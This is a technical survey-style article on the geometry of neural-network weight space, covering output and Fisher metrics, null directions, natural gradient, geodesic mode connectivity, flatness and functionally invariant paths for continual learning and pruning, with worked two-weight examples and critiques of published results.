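Here J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, measure the change by its squared size,

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

which makes JᵀJ the metric for that input. Averaging over N inputs gives the output metric for a dataset:

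g(θ) = (1/N) Σ J(xₙ)ᵀJ(xₙ)

The calculation needs no labels, because g measures how far the outputs move and not whether they are right.

If a step has a component cᵢ along the i-th eigenvector of g, the average squared change in the outputs is Σ λᵢcᵢ², where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is called a null direction, and moving along it leaves the outputs on the data unchanged to first order.

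In the two-weight network f(x) = abx with the single input x = 1, the Jacobian is (b, a), and the matrix g has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its eigenvalue is a² + b² in the direction (b, a) and 0 in the direction (a, −b), since b·a − a·b = 0. At (1, 1) the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, half those of the Hessian of the loss (ab − 1)². For squared error, the Hessian equals 2g at every exact fit. Elsewhere it has another term that depends on the remaining errors.

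Large networks have few sensitive directions. In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 and in two digit classifiers, Raghavan and colleagues found that fewer than one direction in a thousand had an eigenvalue above 0.001. Random steps of length 1 left the VGG-11's accuracy at 88% to 91%, compared with 91% before. A step of similar length along its sensitive directions reduced accuracy to 13%, close to guessing.

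### Why the direction has to be recomputed

A null direction at one point is usually not a null direction at the next. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (1, 1) and moves along its null direction in steps of 10%, each of which changes (a, b) to (1.1a, 0.9b). The table compares this path, where the direction is recomputed after every step, with a straight line in the original direction (1, −1).

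| a | b, recomputed | Output | b, straight line | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 1.21 | 0.81 | 0.980 | 0.79 | 0.956 |
| 1.33 | 0.73 | 0.970 | 0.67 | 0.890 |
| 1.46 | 0.66 | 0.961 | 0.54 | 0.785 |
| 1.61 | 0.59 | 0.951 | 0.39 | 0.627 |

After five steps, a is 1.61 and the output is 0.951. A single straight step to the same a gives an output of 0.63, although g at (1, 1) predicts no change.

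Recomputing the direction leaves some error, because each step multiplies the output by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Smaller steps reduce this error: with steps of 1%, reaching the same a takes about 48 steps, and the output is still 0.995. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path follows the hyperbola ab = 1 exactly.

Raghavan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gradually removed hidden units from trained networks. A digit classifier with 400 hidden units lost only about 10% of its performance when they removed 80% of the units, but it broke down once they removed more than about 90%. The metric changed as they removed units, and the breakdown coincided with the output starting to change much faster. They could not have detected this by measuring the metric only at the trained network.

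### Probabilities and the natural gradient

For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual measure of change is the KL divergence, which compares one probability distribution with another. For a small step it is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where

F = E[∇log p(y|x, θ) ∇log p(y|x, θ)ᵀ]

is the Fisher information matrix. The average runs over inputs x from the data and labels y drawn from the network's own predictions.

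The two metrics can differ on which changes are large. If a two-class classifier converts a score z into a probability p, the Fisher matrix for one input is p(1 − p) times the output metric for z. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same small change in z counts about 25 times less in the Fisher metric for the confident prediction.

Shun-ichi Amari used this matrix in 1998 to define the natural gradient. Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, explains it by asking what ordinary gradient descent minimises. For a small learning rate η, each step approximately minimises

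L(θ + δ) + ‖δ‖²/(2η)

so it trades a lower loss against a larger numerical change in the weights. The natural gradient replaces ‖δ‖² with δᵀFδ, which penalises changes in what the network does. The resulting update is

θ ← θ − ηF⁻¹∇L(θ)

In the two-weight network, the speed of ordinary gradient descent depends on a² + b², so it is much higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). If the update uses g instead of F, and inverts it only in the direction that is not null, the output changes at the rate

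d(ab)/dt = −L′(ab)

The factor a² + b² has disappeared, so both networks learn at the same speed.

Ollivier tested a simplified natural gradient, which treats the incoming weights of each unit separately, on a small network that had to compress and reproduce 16 random 100-bit strings. After the same computing time, the average loss per string was 25 or 36 bits with ordinary training, depending on the activation function, and 0.3 to 1.5 bits with the simplified natural gradient. A common substitute for the Fisher matrix, which uses the correct labels instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions, did little better than ordinary training, with a loss of 25 to 28 bits.

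### Networks at zero distance

The output metric g of a large network gives zero length to steps along its null directions, whereas a proper Riemannian metric gives every nonzero step a positive length. For N inputs and K outputs, g has at most NK nonzero eigenvalues, which matches the earlier count of equations. VGG-16 therefore has more than 14 million null directions on the CIFAR-10 training images.

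The same count may not show that a language model has null directions, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20,000 predictions give a billion outputs. But a transformer's symmetries provide null directions whatever the data. An attention head of size 64 typically has 4,096 of them from its value and output matrices alone. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, analyse how the Fisher matrix degenerates along such symmetries.

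Different points can therefore be at distance zero under the output metric, which makes it a semi-metric (much of the literature says pseudo-metric or singular metric). Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, proved that two networks are at distance zero exactly when a path joins them along which all outputs on the training data stay the same. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are at distance zero. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also give the same output, but the distance between them is 2, because distance counts changes along the path and every path between them passes through a point where the output is 0.

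Singular Riemannian geometry studies metrics of this kind. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, start from a metric on the outputs and carry it back through each layer. Under suitable conditions, the points at zero distance from one another form smooth families. One can trace such a family by solving

θ′(t) = v(θ(t)), with g(θ)v(θ) = 0

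which means always moving in a direction that is null at the current point. For the two-weight network the equations are a′ = a and b′ = −b. Starting from (1, 1), the solution is (eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ), which stays on the hyperbola. Benfenati and Marta mainly trace families of inputs that give the same output, but they point out that the method also applies to the weights of the first layer.

The tracing can go wrong where the number of null directions changes. At (0, 0), the Jacobian of the two-weight network is zero, so every direction is null. But moving to (s, s) changes the output by s², which the first-order metric does not measure.

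Roy and colleagues show that ignoring the curvature of these families can make sampled networks inaccurate. Some Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about a network's weights by sampling other networks from a Gaussian around those weights. The data don't constrain the weights along null directions, so the samples spread far along them in straight lines and leave the region where the outputs stay the same. For a digit classifier with 44,000 weights, the sampled networks were only 14.6% accurate on MNIST. Roy and colleagues instead took several small random steps, recomputing the metric after each one and avoiding null directions, which raised accuracy to 98.7%. For a ResNet with 270,000 weights on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 90.5%, although there they had to keep the Gaussian narrow to get usable samples. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recomputing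 the metric and how much came from avoiding null directions.

Another way to handle zero distances is to treat each family of equivalent networks as a single point in a smaller space, the quotient space. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for well-behaved weights in shallow networks, the outputs on a finite sample define a proper metric once the symmetries are removed. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) defines the distance between two points in the quotient space as the smallest distance between a network in one family and a network in the other. Weight matching similarly looks for the reordering that brings two networks closest together.

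### Geodesics between trained networks

A geodesic is a curve that is as short as possible between nearby points on it. On a globe, geodesics are arcs of great circles, which look curved on most maps. Tan, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Geodesic Mode Connectivity*, proposed that low-loss curves between trained networks are geodesics of the Fisher metric, and tested the idea as follows:

1. Train two ResNet-20 networks of four times the standard width on CIFAR-10, from different random seeds.
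2. Reorder the units of one network with weight matching. A high barrier remained on the straight line.
3. Place 25 networks at equal distances on this line, and fix the two at the ends.
4. Adjust the others by gradient descent to reduce the total difference between the predictions of neighbouring networks.

The method measures the difference in output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. For small steps, eight times this divergence equals the squared Fisher length, so the method shortens the path without computing the Fisher matrix. It uses training images but no labels.

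All the networks on the resulting path had low loss on both training and test data. The path was longer than the straight line in ordinary distance but shorter in output distance. Its short output distance helps explain the low loss, because the root-mean-square difference in output between any network on a path and either end cannot exceed the path's length under the output metric. A short path between two good classifiers is therefore unlikely to contain bad ones.

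Tan and colleagues hypothesise that all geodesics between SGD solutions have low loss, but they report results for only one architecture and dataset and do not compare their path with the trained curves of Garipov and colleagues. They also describe the constant-speed geodesic as unique, but it is not unique when the metric is singular. A detour in a null direction adds no length, so many paths through weight space can be equally short, and the path the search finds depends partly on where it starts.

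The word is also used when distance is measured in the ordinary way but the path must stay on the set of minima. In the two-weight network, the path along the hyperbola from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10) is about 18.3 long, compared with 14.0 for the straight line. *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) reports that the ratio of path length to straight-line distance is close to 1 for typical pairs of minima in large networks and falls towards 1 as width grows, so the curves between wide networks are nearly straight by this measure.

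Geodesics can also help a network adjust to damage. Raghavan and colleagues removed 30 convolution filters and 1,000 other units from a VGG network along a path. Accuracy collapsed when the remaining weights stayed fixed, but adjusting them along a geodesic preserved it. Functionally invariant paths apply the same geometry to learning a new task.

### The dispute over flatness

Researchers have long suspected that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised two objections to this idea.

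One objection relies on the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, without changing how well the network generalises. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not help, since they also proved that this volume is infinite for every nontrivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

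The other objection concerns reparametrisation, which means describing the same network with different numbers. For a single weight θ with loss (θ − 1)², the second derivative of the loss is 2. If we write θ = 10ψ, the loss becomes (10ψ − 1)², and its second derivative with respect to ψ is 200, even though the network is the same and only the unit of measurement has changed.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that this inconsistency arises because the calculation transforms the Hessian but forgets the metric. A step dψ corresponds to a step of 10dψ in θ, so a metric of 1 for θ becomes 100 for ψ. Dividing the curvature by the metric gives 2/1 in one case and 200/100 in the other. In general, they measure flatness by the eigenvalues, trace or determinant of

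E = G⁻¹H

and prove that these don't depend on the choice of coordinates. This works for any valid metric, including ordinary distance, provided that it transforms correctly.

Their reply answers only the objection about reparametrisation, and they explicitly leave symmetry to future work. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in one weight space, not two descriptions of the same point. With ordinary distance, G is the identity at both, so the eigenvalues are still 4 at the first and about 200 at the second.

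Using the output metric for G removes this difference, but under squared error it also makes every exact solution look equally sharp, whether or not it generalises. At an exact fit, H equals 2g, so the ratio of curvature to metric is 2 in every direction that is not null. A useful measure of flatness has to ignore symmetries but still reflect some of the other differences between solutions.

Adaptive sharpness (2021) measures each change in a weight relative to the weight's size. By this measure, the largest eigenvalue is 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But adaptive sharpness does not account for the invertible changes inside attention heads, and earlier studies had found little or no link between flatness and generalisation in transformers. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) treats all networks related by these symmetries as one point and looks for the largest rise in loss within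 a short geodesic distance of it. In large vision transformers and language models, this rise correlated more strongly with generalisation than any previous measure had.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) proves a bound for networks with one output that fit their data exactly. If a solution is stable under SGD with batch size B and learning rate η, meaning that small deviations do not grow on average, the trace of the Hessian on the quotient space is at most 2B/η. A low trace limits how much small changes in the input can change the output, and under further assumptions this limits the error on new data. In a test on a network with ten hidden units, the bound held for all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate. The theorem describes a version of SGD that takes steps on the quotient space, so how closely it applies to ordinary training depends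 on the metric chosen there.

Even a measure without these inconsistencies may not always predict generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly, and relates the models' sharpness to the shape of the boundary between classes.

### Computing the metric for large models

A model with a billion weights has an output metric with 10¹⁸ entries. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) notes that storage grows with the square of the number of weights, and the computation needed for inversion grows with the cube. Many calculations can avoid the full matrix. Tan and colleagues, for example, found the length of a small step by comparing the outputs before and after it. Multiplying the metric g by a single direction v requires only Jv and then Jᵀ(Jv), which software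 can compute without storing J.

For a small dataset, one can work with JJᵀ instead of JᵀJ. Roy and colleagues point out that the two have the same nonzero eigenvalues. With 100 images and ten outputs, JJᵀ has only 1,000 rows and columns, however many weights the network has.

Methods that need an inverse usually approximate the matrix. The approximation that takes the least computation keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, but it can miss the null directions. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, both diagonal entries are 1, so the diagonal approximation gives the steps (s, s) and (s, −s) the same squared length, 2s². The full metric gives 4s² and 0, respectively.

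K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, keeps more of the structure. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) explains, the gradient of one layer's weights for a single example is exactly a product of the layer's input and the error signal that reaches it from the output. K-FAC treats the two as independent and approximates the layer's part of the Fisher matrix by

F_ℓ ≈ A ⊗ B

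where A averages products of pairs of inputs, B averages products of pairs of error signals, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and B together have about 34 million.

K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, so it can miss null directions that depend on them. Because a and b belong to different layers, K-FAC keeps only the diagonal of their metric, and rescaling them appears to change the output even though it does not. This may matter little for choosing a training step, but it is a serious drawback for finding moves that leave a network's behaviour unchanged.

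A singular matrix has no inverse, so practical methods add a small multiple of the identity, which is called damping. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the damped matrix no longer measures change in output alone. In Ollivier's experiment, damping made two equivalent versions of a network follow different paths after about a dozen steps, although both performed equally well in the end.

Recent work applies these approximations to larger models. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) describes a method for compressing language models with billions of weights. The method replaces the single product in K-FAC with a sum of several products, then replaces the diagonal of the result with the exact one, which made the approximation noticeably more accurate. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (2026) saves time during training by reusing the same Fisher matrix for several steps.

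Reusing the matrix is reasonable while the weights stay close to where it was computed. Farther away, reusing it causes the same kind of error as the straight line from (1, 1). Compressing a model may require the metric at only one point, but following a long path that preserves the outputs requires recomputing it repeatedly, and the total computation grows with the number of updates.

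## Functionally invariant paths as a method of adaptation

A functionally invariant path (FIP) consists of many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a new task while changing the network's outputs on old data as little as possible. The algorithm recomputes the output metric after every step, because a direction that barely changes those outputs at one point may change them a lot at the next. An FIP starts at a trained network and can end at any network that meets the new goal, whereas a curve between two trained networks has both ends fixed.

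Raghavan, Thomson and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in October 2024. Caltech, where the group worked, traces the idea to research on birds that relearn their songs after a brain injury. The algorithm developed from two 2020 papers, one on damaged networks and one on deliberately removing weights.

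### Forerunners: damage and pruning

Raghavan and colleagues wanted a network to adjust its remaining weights while it was losing others. The networks in which a given set of weights is zero form a flat surface in weight space, which they call the damage hyperplane. Their method approaches it in steps δ that minimise

δᵀgδ − βδᵀv, subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.01

Here g is the output metric and v points from the current weights towards the hyperplane. The first term is the squared change in output, the second rewards progress towards the hyperplane, and β sets the balance between them.

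A network with two weights shows how the remaining weights compensate. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ equals x₂ in all the data, so that only the sum w₁ + w₂ matters. Setting w₁ to zero at the point (1, 1) halves the output. With a small β, the rule instead lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by almost the same amount at each step. The weights end close to (0, 2), where the output is nearly unchanged.

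Every network on the path that removed 30 filters and 1,000 other units from VGG-11 was more than 87% accurate on CIFAR-10. In another test, Raghavan and colleagues removed 50 of the 60 filters in the first layer. Their method needed at most ten epochs of updates, compared with 70 for a conventional procedure that removes one unit at a time and retrains after each removal. The epoch counts may overstate the saving, since a step that uses the metric takes more computation than an ordinary training step. The method could also restore filters, and it moved the network between versions of different sizes within five epochs.

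Raghavan and Thomson (2020), in *Sparsifying networks by traversing Geodesics*, applied the same rule to pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. A digit classifier was still 96.8% accurate on MNIST after losing 70% of its weights.

The same paper describes a first experiment on catastrophic forgetting. A network that was 99% accurate on MNIST fell to 10%, no better than guessing, after ordinary training on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Raghavan and Thomson then trained a separate network for each dataset and moved the MNIST network's weights towards those of the other, using the metric to limit changes in its outputs on MNIST. Some networks along the way were 80% accurate on both datasets, which is far better than 10% on MNIST but still 19 percentage points below the original accuracy.

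The choice of destination may explain part of this loss. Many networks can classify clothing, and the one that training produced may not be close to any network that does both tasks well. FIP avoids this problem by using the gradient of the new task's loss instead of a fixed destination.

### One step of the algorithm

At the current weights θ, the algorithm looks for the step δ that minimises

δᵀgδ + βδᵀ∇L₂(θ), with ‖δ‖ = ε

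The metric g comes from old data, L₂ is the loss for the new goal, and ε is the step length. The second term is most negative when δ points in the direction of steepest descent of L₂, so minimising it favours progress towards the new goal. For a new skill, L₂ is the usual training loss on the new examples. For pruning, it can be the distance to a hyperplane on which the chosen weights are zero.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

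δ = −(β/2)(g + μI)⁻¹∇L₂(θ)

where μ is a positive number that gives the step the right length. If the gradient has a component cᵢ along an eigenvector of g with eigenvalue λᵢ, the step's component in that direction is

−(β/2) · cᵢ/(λᵢ + μ)

The step therefore keeps most of the gradient in directions where λᵢ is small and little of it where λᵢ is large. It has the same form as a damped natural gradient step, except that FIP takes the metric from the old task and the gradient from the new one, whereas the natural gradient takes both from the task being trained.

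One iteration runs as follows:

1. Pass a batch of old inputs through the current network and use its outputs to define the metric.
2. Compute the gradient of the new loss on a batch of new examples.
3. Find the step δ that gives the best balance between the two terms.
4. Add δ to the weights and return to step 1.

The algorithm doesn't need labels for the old examples, but it does need their inputs or similar ones. This rules out the simplest use of the method when the developer of a pretrained model hasn't released its training data. The requirement also grows with each task, so learning a third task requires inputs from the first two.

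Step 3 solves a system of linear equations. Standard methods can do this by repeatedly multiplying the matrix g by one direction at a time, without storing g. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few ordinary training steps on the old batch, and a single FIP step may need dozens of them. An approximation can reduce the computation but loses some accuracy.

### How drift builds up

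The penalty discourages changes in the old outputs but does not forbid them. A small example shows how the changes add up. Let f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again, with one old example and one new one:

- the old input is (1, 0), with target 1
- the new input is (1, 1), with target 3

The network starts at (1, 0), which fits the old example. The old output is w₁, so the metric's only sensitive direction is along w₁, with eigenvalue 1. The new loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², and its gradient at the start is (−4, −4). Ordinary gradient descent would therefore raise both weights equally.

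With a step length of 0.1 and β = 0.0123, the solution has μ = 0.25, and the first step is

δ = (β/2) · (4/1.25, 4/0.25) ≈ (0.020, 0.098)

The step raises w₂ five times as much as w₁. The table compares the resulting path with gradient descent at the same step length.

| Steps | Old output, FIP | New output, FIP | Old output, gradient descent | New output, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
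| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 2.14 | 1.71 | 2.41 |
| 14 | 1.18 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.98 |
| 18 | 1.20 | 2.98 | – | – |

Gradient descent doubles the output on the old example, while FIP raises it by 20%, although changing w₂ alone would have given the weights (1, 2), which fit both examples exactly.

The drift remains because each step measures change from the step before it, not from the original network. Once the old output has moved to 1.20, the next step is meant to keep it near 1.20, not return it to 1. A penalty on the distance from the original outputs would correct this, but the algorithm would have to store those outputs or keep a copy of the original network.

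A smaller β reduces the drift. Halving β in this example lowers the final error on the old output from 0.20 to about 0.11, and the path takes roughly the same number of steps. In a large network, a small β can slow learning if most of the new task's gradient lies in directions that also affect the old outputs.

Shortening the steps without changing β makes the drift worse, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the step length while the reward for progress shrinks only in proportion to it. With a step length of 0.01 and the same β, the first step raises w₁ three-quarters as much as w₂, and in the limit of very small steps the path becomes ordinary gradient descent. To benefit from the greater accuracy of short steps, one has to reduce β along with the step length.

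### Results on transformers

The FIP team tested the method on image and text transformers. The table's accuracy figures come from the September 2023 revision of the preprint, except for the last comparison score, which Jacob Devlin and colleagues reported in 2018 for the smaller of their two original BERT models.

| Network and test | FIP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, five CIFAR-100 tasks learned in turn | 91.2% | 94.5% when trained on all five at once |
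| BERT, Yelp accuracy after learning IMDB | about 70% | 17% after ordinary fine-tuning |
| DeiT with 40% of its weights removed, ImageNet | 80.22% | 81.56% with a specialised pruning method |
| BERT with 50% of its weights removed, SST-2 | 81.65% | 93.5% for the dense model |

In the first experiment, ViT-B learned five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, one group after another. Training on all groups at once is a natural upper benchmark for accuracy, because the network then has nothing to forget. FIP had an error rate of 8.8%, compared with 5.5% for the benchmark, which is 60% more errors.

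A lack of null directions does not seem to explain this gap. Each group has 5,000 training images, so the first four have 20,000. Preserving 50 outputs on each image would impose a million equations on ViT-B's weights, which number about 86 million. Most directions in weight space therefore leave the old training outputs unchanged to first order. The average accuracy doesn't show how much of the gap comes from forgetting old classes and how much from learning new ones less well.

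The BERT experiment started with a model that predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews. The model then learned to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset, reaching 92% accuracy while its Yelp accuracy stayed near 70%. After ordinary fine-tuning, Yelp accuracy was 17%. Guessing among the five possible ratings would give about 20%, so that model had lost the old skill.

This is the clearest success of the four, but ordinary fine-tuning is a weak baseline because it ignores the old data. FIP needs the Yelp reviews to compute its metric. Someone who still has those reviews could mix them into the fine-tuning data, which is simpler and often prevents much of the forgetting. Comparing FIP with that approach would show how much the geometry helps.

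Pruning caused a clearer drop in accuracy. DeiT is an image transformer with the same basic design as ViT, and its dense base version has an accuracy of about 81.8%. Removing 40% of the weights with FIP lowered accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, while the specialised method lost almost nothing. FIP's advantage here is that the same rule handles both pruning and new tasks.

The drop in accuracy was much larger for BERT on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gives about 50%. The pruned model made nearly three times as many errors as the dense one. The two scores may come from different sentences. The pruned model's 81.65% exactly matches 712 correct answers on the 872 validation sentences, whereas Devlin and colleagues reported results on a separate test set. Using different sentences is unlikely to account for a 12-point gap.

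### Three hundred linked models

Every step along a path produces a complete network, so a path yields many models. The FIP team generated 300 BERT models linked by such paths. A user could choose one with a suitable balance of size and performance on different tasks, without a separate training run for each model.

The 300 models provide little evidence about how solutions in general are connected, because they all descend from a shared starting point and the method built the links between them as it went. Juneja and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned their 100 BERT models separately and found two groups with a barrier between them. The FIP models show how far one can move from a trained BERT in chosen directions, but not that an FIP would lead from one of those groups to the other.

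### An ensemble against adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a classifier fail. The attacker computes how the loss depends on each pixel and changes the pixels in the direction that raises it. An ensemble of ten networks from functionally invariant paths classified 55.6% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images correctly.

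Like fast geometric ensembling, this approach avoids training every member from scratch. The ensemble can help only because its ten networks agree on ordinary images and differ on altered ones. If outputs stayed the same on every input along the invariant path, combining the networks would bring no benefit.

The test was also easier than it may sound, because the team made the adversarial images with a surrogate, a separate network that stood in for the target. Such images often fool other networks too, but they exploit the surrogate's weaknesses rather than the ensemble's. An attacker with access to the ensemble could average the gradients of all ten members and look for changes that mislead most of them at once. The 55.6% accuracy therefore measures resistance to transferred attacks, and accuracy under a direct attack would probably be lower.

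### Adaptation without loss

Caltech announced that the method allows changes to a network "without losing previously encoded information". The BERT result on Yelp nearly fits this description, but the pruned BERT does not, and the ViT result does not show how much the network forgot.

The claim also depends on which information is meant, because the metric covers only the old inputs used to compute it. When BERT learned to classify film reviews, the Yelp data protected its ability to rate reviews, but not the pretrained model's other abilities, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The ensemble relies on this freedom to change on other inputs, but in an adapted model it is a risk, because nobody measures what changed outside the chosen data. For a chatbot with thousands of uses, it would be hard to assemble old inputs that represent them all.

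A network can also keep the same outputs while changing how it produces them. For example, if objects always appear with the same backgrounds in the old images, the metric doesn't penalise a shift from recognising the objects to recognising the backgrounds.

The word "geodesic" needs a similar qualification. Raghavan and Thomson start from the standard geodesic equation,

d²wⁿ/dt² + Σ Γⁿᵢⱼ (dwⁱ/dt)(dwʲ/dt) = 0

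in which w is the list of weights and the coefficients Γ, called Christoffel symbols, describe how the metric changes from point to point. Raghavan and colleagues note that the number of these coefficients grows with the cube of the number of weights. For BERT's 110 million weights, that is more than 10²⁴. The formula for Γ also contains the inverse of g, which does not exist when the network has null directions. Both papers therefore replace the equation with the step-by-step rule and call the result an approximate geodesic.

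The approximation differs from a geodesic by more than numerical error, because the gradient of the new loss changes the direction of an FIP at every step. A geodesic is determined by its starting point and initial direction, or by its two ends, so the new loss does not affect the route in between. An FIP therefore need not be the shortest path to a network that does both tasks. In the example with two weights, the shortest path has length zero in the output metric, since changing w₂ alone never affects the old output, while the FIP has length 0.20.

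### Work since 2024

A brief search in December 2026 found no independent replication of the FIP results, no comparison by another group and no published use on a larger model, though such work may exist. The largest current language models have roughly ten thousand times as many weights as BERT, so the published experiments do not show whether the method works at that scale. According to Caltech, Raghavan and Thomson co-founded a company, Yurts, in 2022 to develop the algorithm further and deploy machine-learning systems.

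Other researchers have pursued a similar aim with simpler approximations. Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation*, use the update

θ ← θ − η∇L/(F + λ + γS)

where the division applies to each weight separately. F is the diagonal of a Fisher matrix, computed on up to 500 stored examples with their correct labels. S records how much each weight helped to lower the loss on earlier tasks, and λ and γ are constants. The update resembles the solution for an FIP step, with one number per weight in place of the full metric. Since a diagonal matrix can miss interactions between weights, the method uses S to protect weights that F wrongly marks as safe to change.

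On ten groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, the final accuracy was 17.6%, compared with 12.1% for the next best method and 7.8% for ordinary training. This result is not comparable with FIP's 91.2%, because ViT-B was trained on only five groups. Aguilar and colleagues also trained a small ResNet from scratch, without giving it the group each image came from. They did not test FIP.

Their experiments give some idea of how much a local metric contributes. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 results over five runs.

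| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.0 ± 0.2% |
| Fisher diagonal only | 47.0 ± 2.6% |
| Training history only | 50.4 ± 1.0% |
| Both | 51.6 ± 0.6% |

Adding the Fisher diagonal to the training history raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. All versions of the method also mix stored examples into training, so the large gain over ordinary training doesn't come from geometry alone. On CORe50, a collection of object images from different settings, the full method scored 77.9%, compared with 77.4% for mixing in stored examples alone. A more accurate metric might raise accuracy further, but these results don't show that it would.

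The same study illustrates how too much protection against forgetting can keep a network from learning new tasks. OCAR, which uses the more detailed K-FAC approximation, forgot the least on CIFAR-100 but had by far the most difficulty learning new classes, and its final accuracy was 3.1%. A network that learns little has little to forget, so a low forgetting score is meaningful only when considered with performance on the new tasks. Aguilar and colleagues ran OCAR themselves, and its developers might have obtained better results with other settings.

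The size of the metric remains an obstacle for language models. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a full Fisher matrix as requiring too much compute and memory to estimate and store at that scale. FIP can work without storing the matrix, but it still needs many products with it at every point along the path. The 2026 method avoids both the storage and the products by protecting the leading singular directions of the pretrained weight matrices. These overlap with the most sensitive directions under the Fisher matrix, and computing them requires no old data.

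## Fine-tuning in directions chosen to protect earlier abilities

The FIP method recomputes the output metric after every step. Most other methods for protecting earlier abilities fix the protected directions once, at the end of the earlier training. This takes far less computation, but it works only while those directions remain the ones that affect the earlier abilities.

### Penalising changes to important weights

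James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). After a network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task. It then trains on task B with the loss

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* is the network's weights after training on task A, Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) explains, the penalty slows learning in the weights most relevant to earlier tasks.

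EWC measures change from a fixed point, so it avoids the gradual drift of an FIP. In the earlier example, the FIP raised the old output of the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from 1 to 1.20. EWC minimises (w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)², which has its minimum at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. These weights fit both examples exactly.

The penalty is less suitable when weights interact. In the network f(x) = abx at (a, b) = (1, 1), both weights have an importance of 1. Moving to (2, 0.5) leaves the function unchanged but gives a penalty of 0.625λ, while moving to (0.5, 0.5) cuts the output to a quarter and gives a penalty of only 0.25λ.

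Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the EWC study *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* under the same title, using images of handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels shuffled. Networks trained with EWC forgot much less than those trained in the ordinary way, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

### Removing part of the gradient

Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019). The method stores the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples, and removes from each new gradient g the part that lies along them. If the stored directions v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular to one another, the result is

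g̃ = g − Σ (g·vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ

A small step against g̃ leaves the old outputs unchanged to first order. In the example above, the stored direction is (1, 0), so only w₂ changes and the network again reaches (1, 2).

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the memory and the computation per update grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, storing 1,000 gradients means storing 10¹² numbers.

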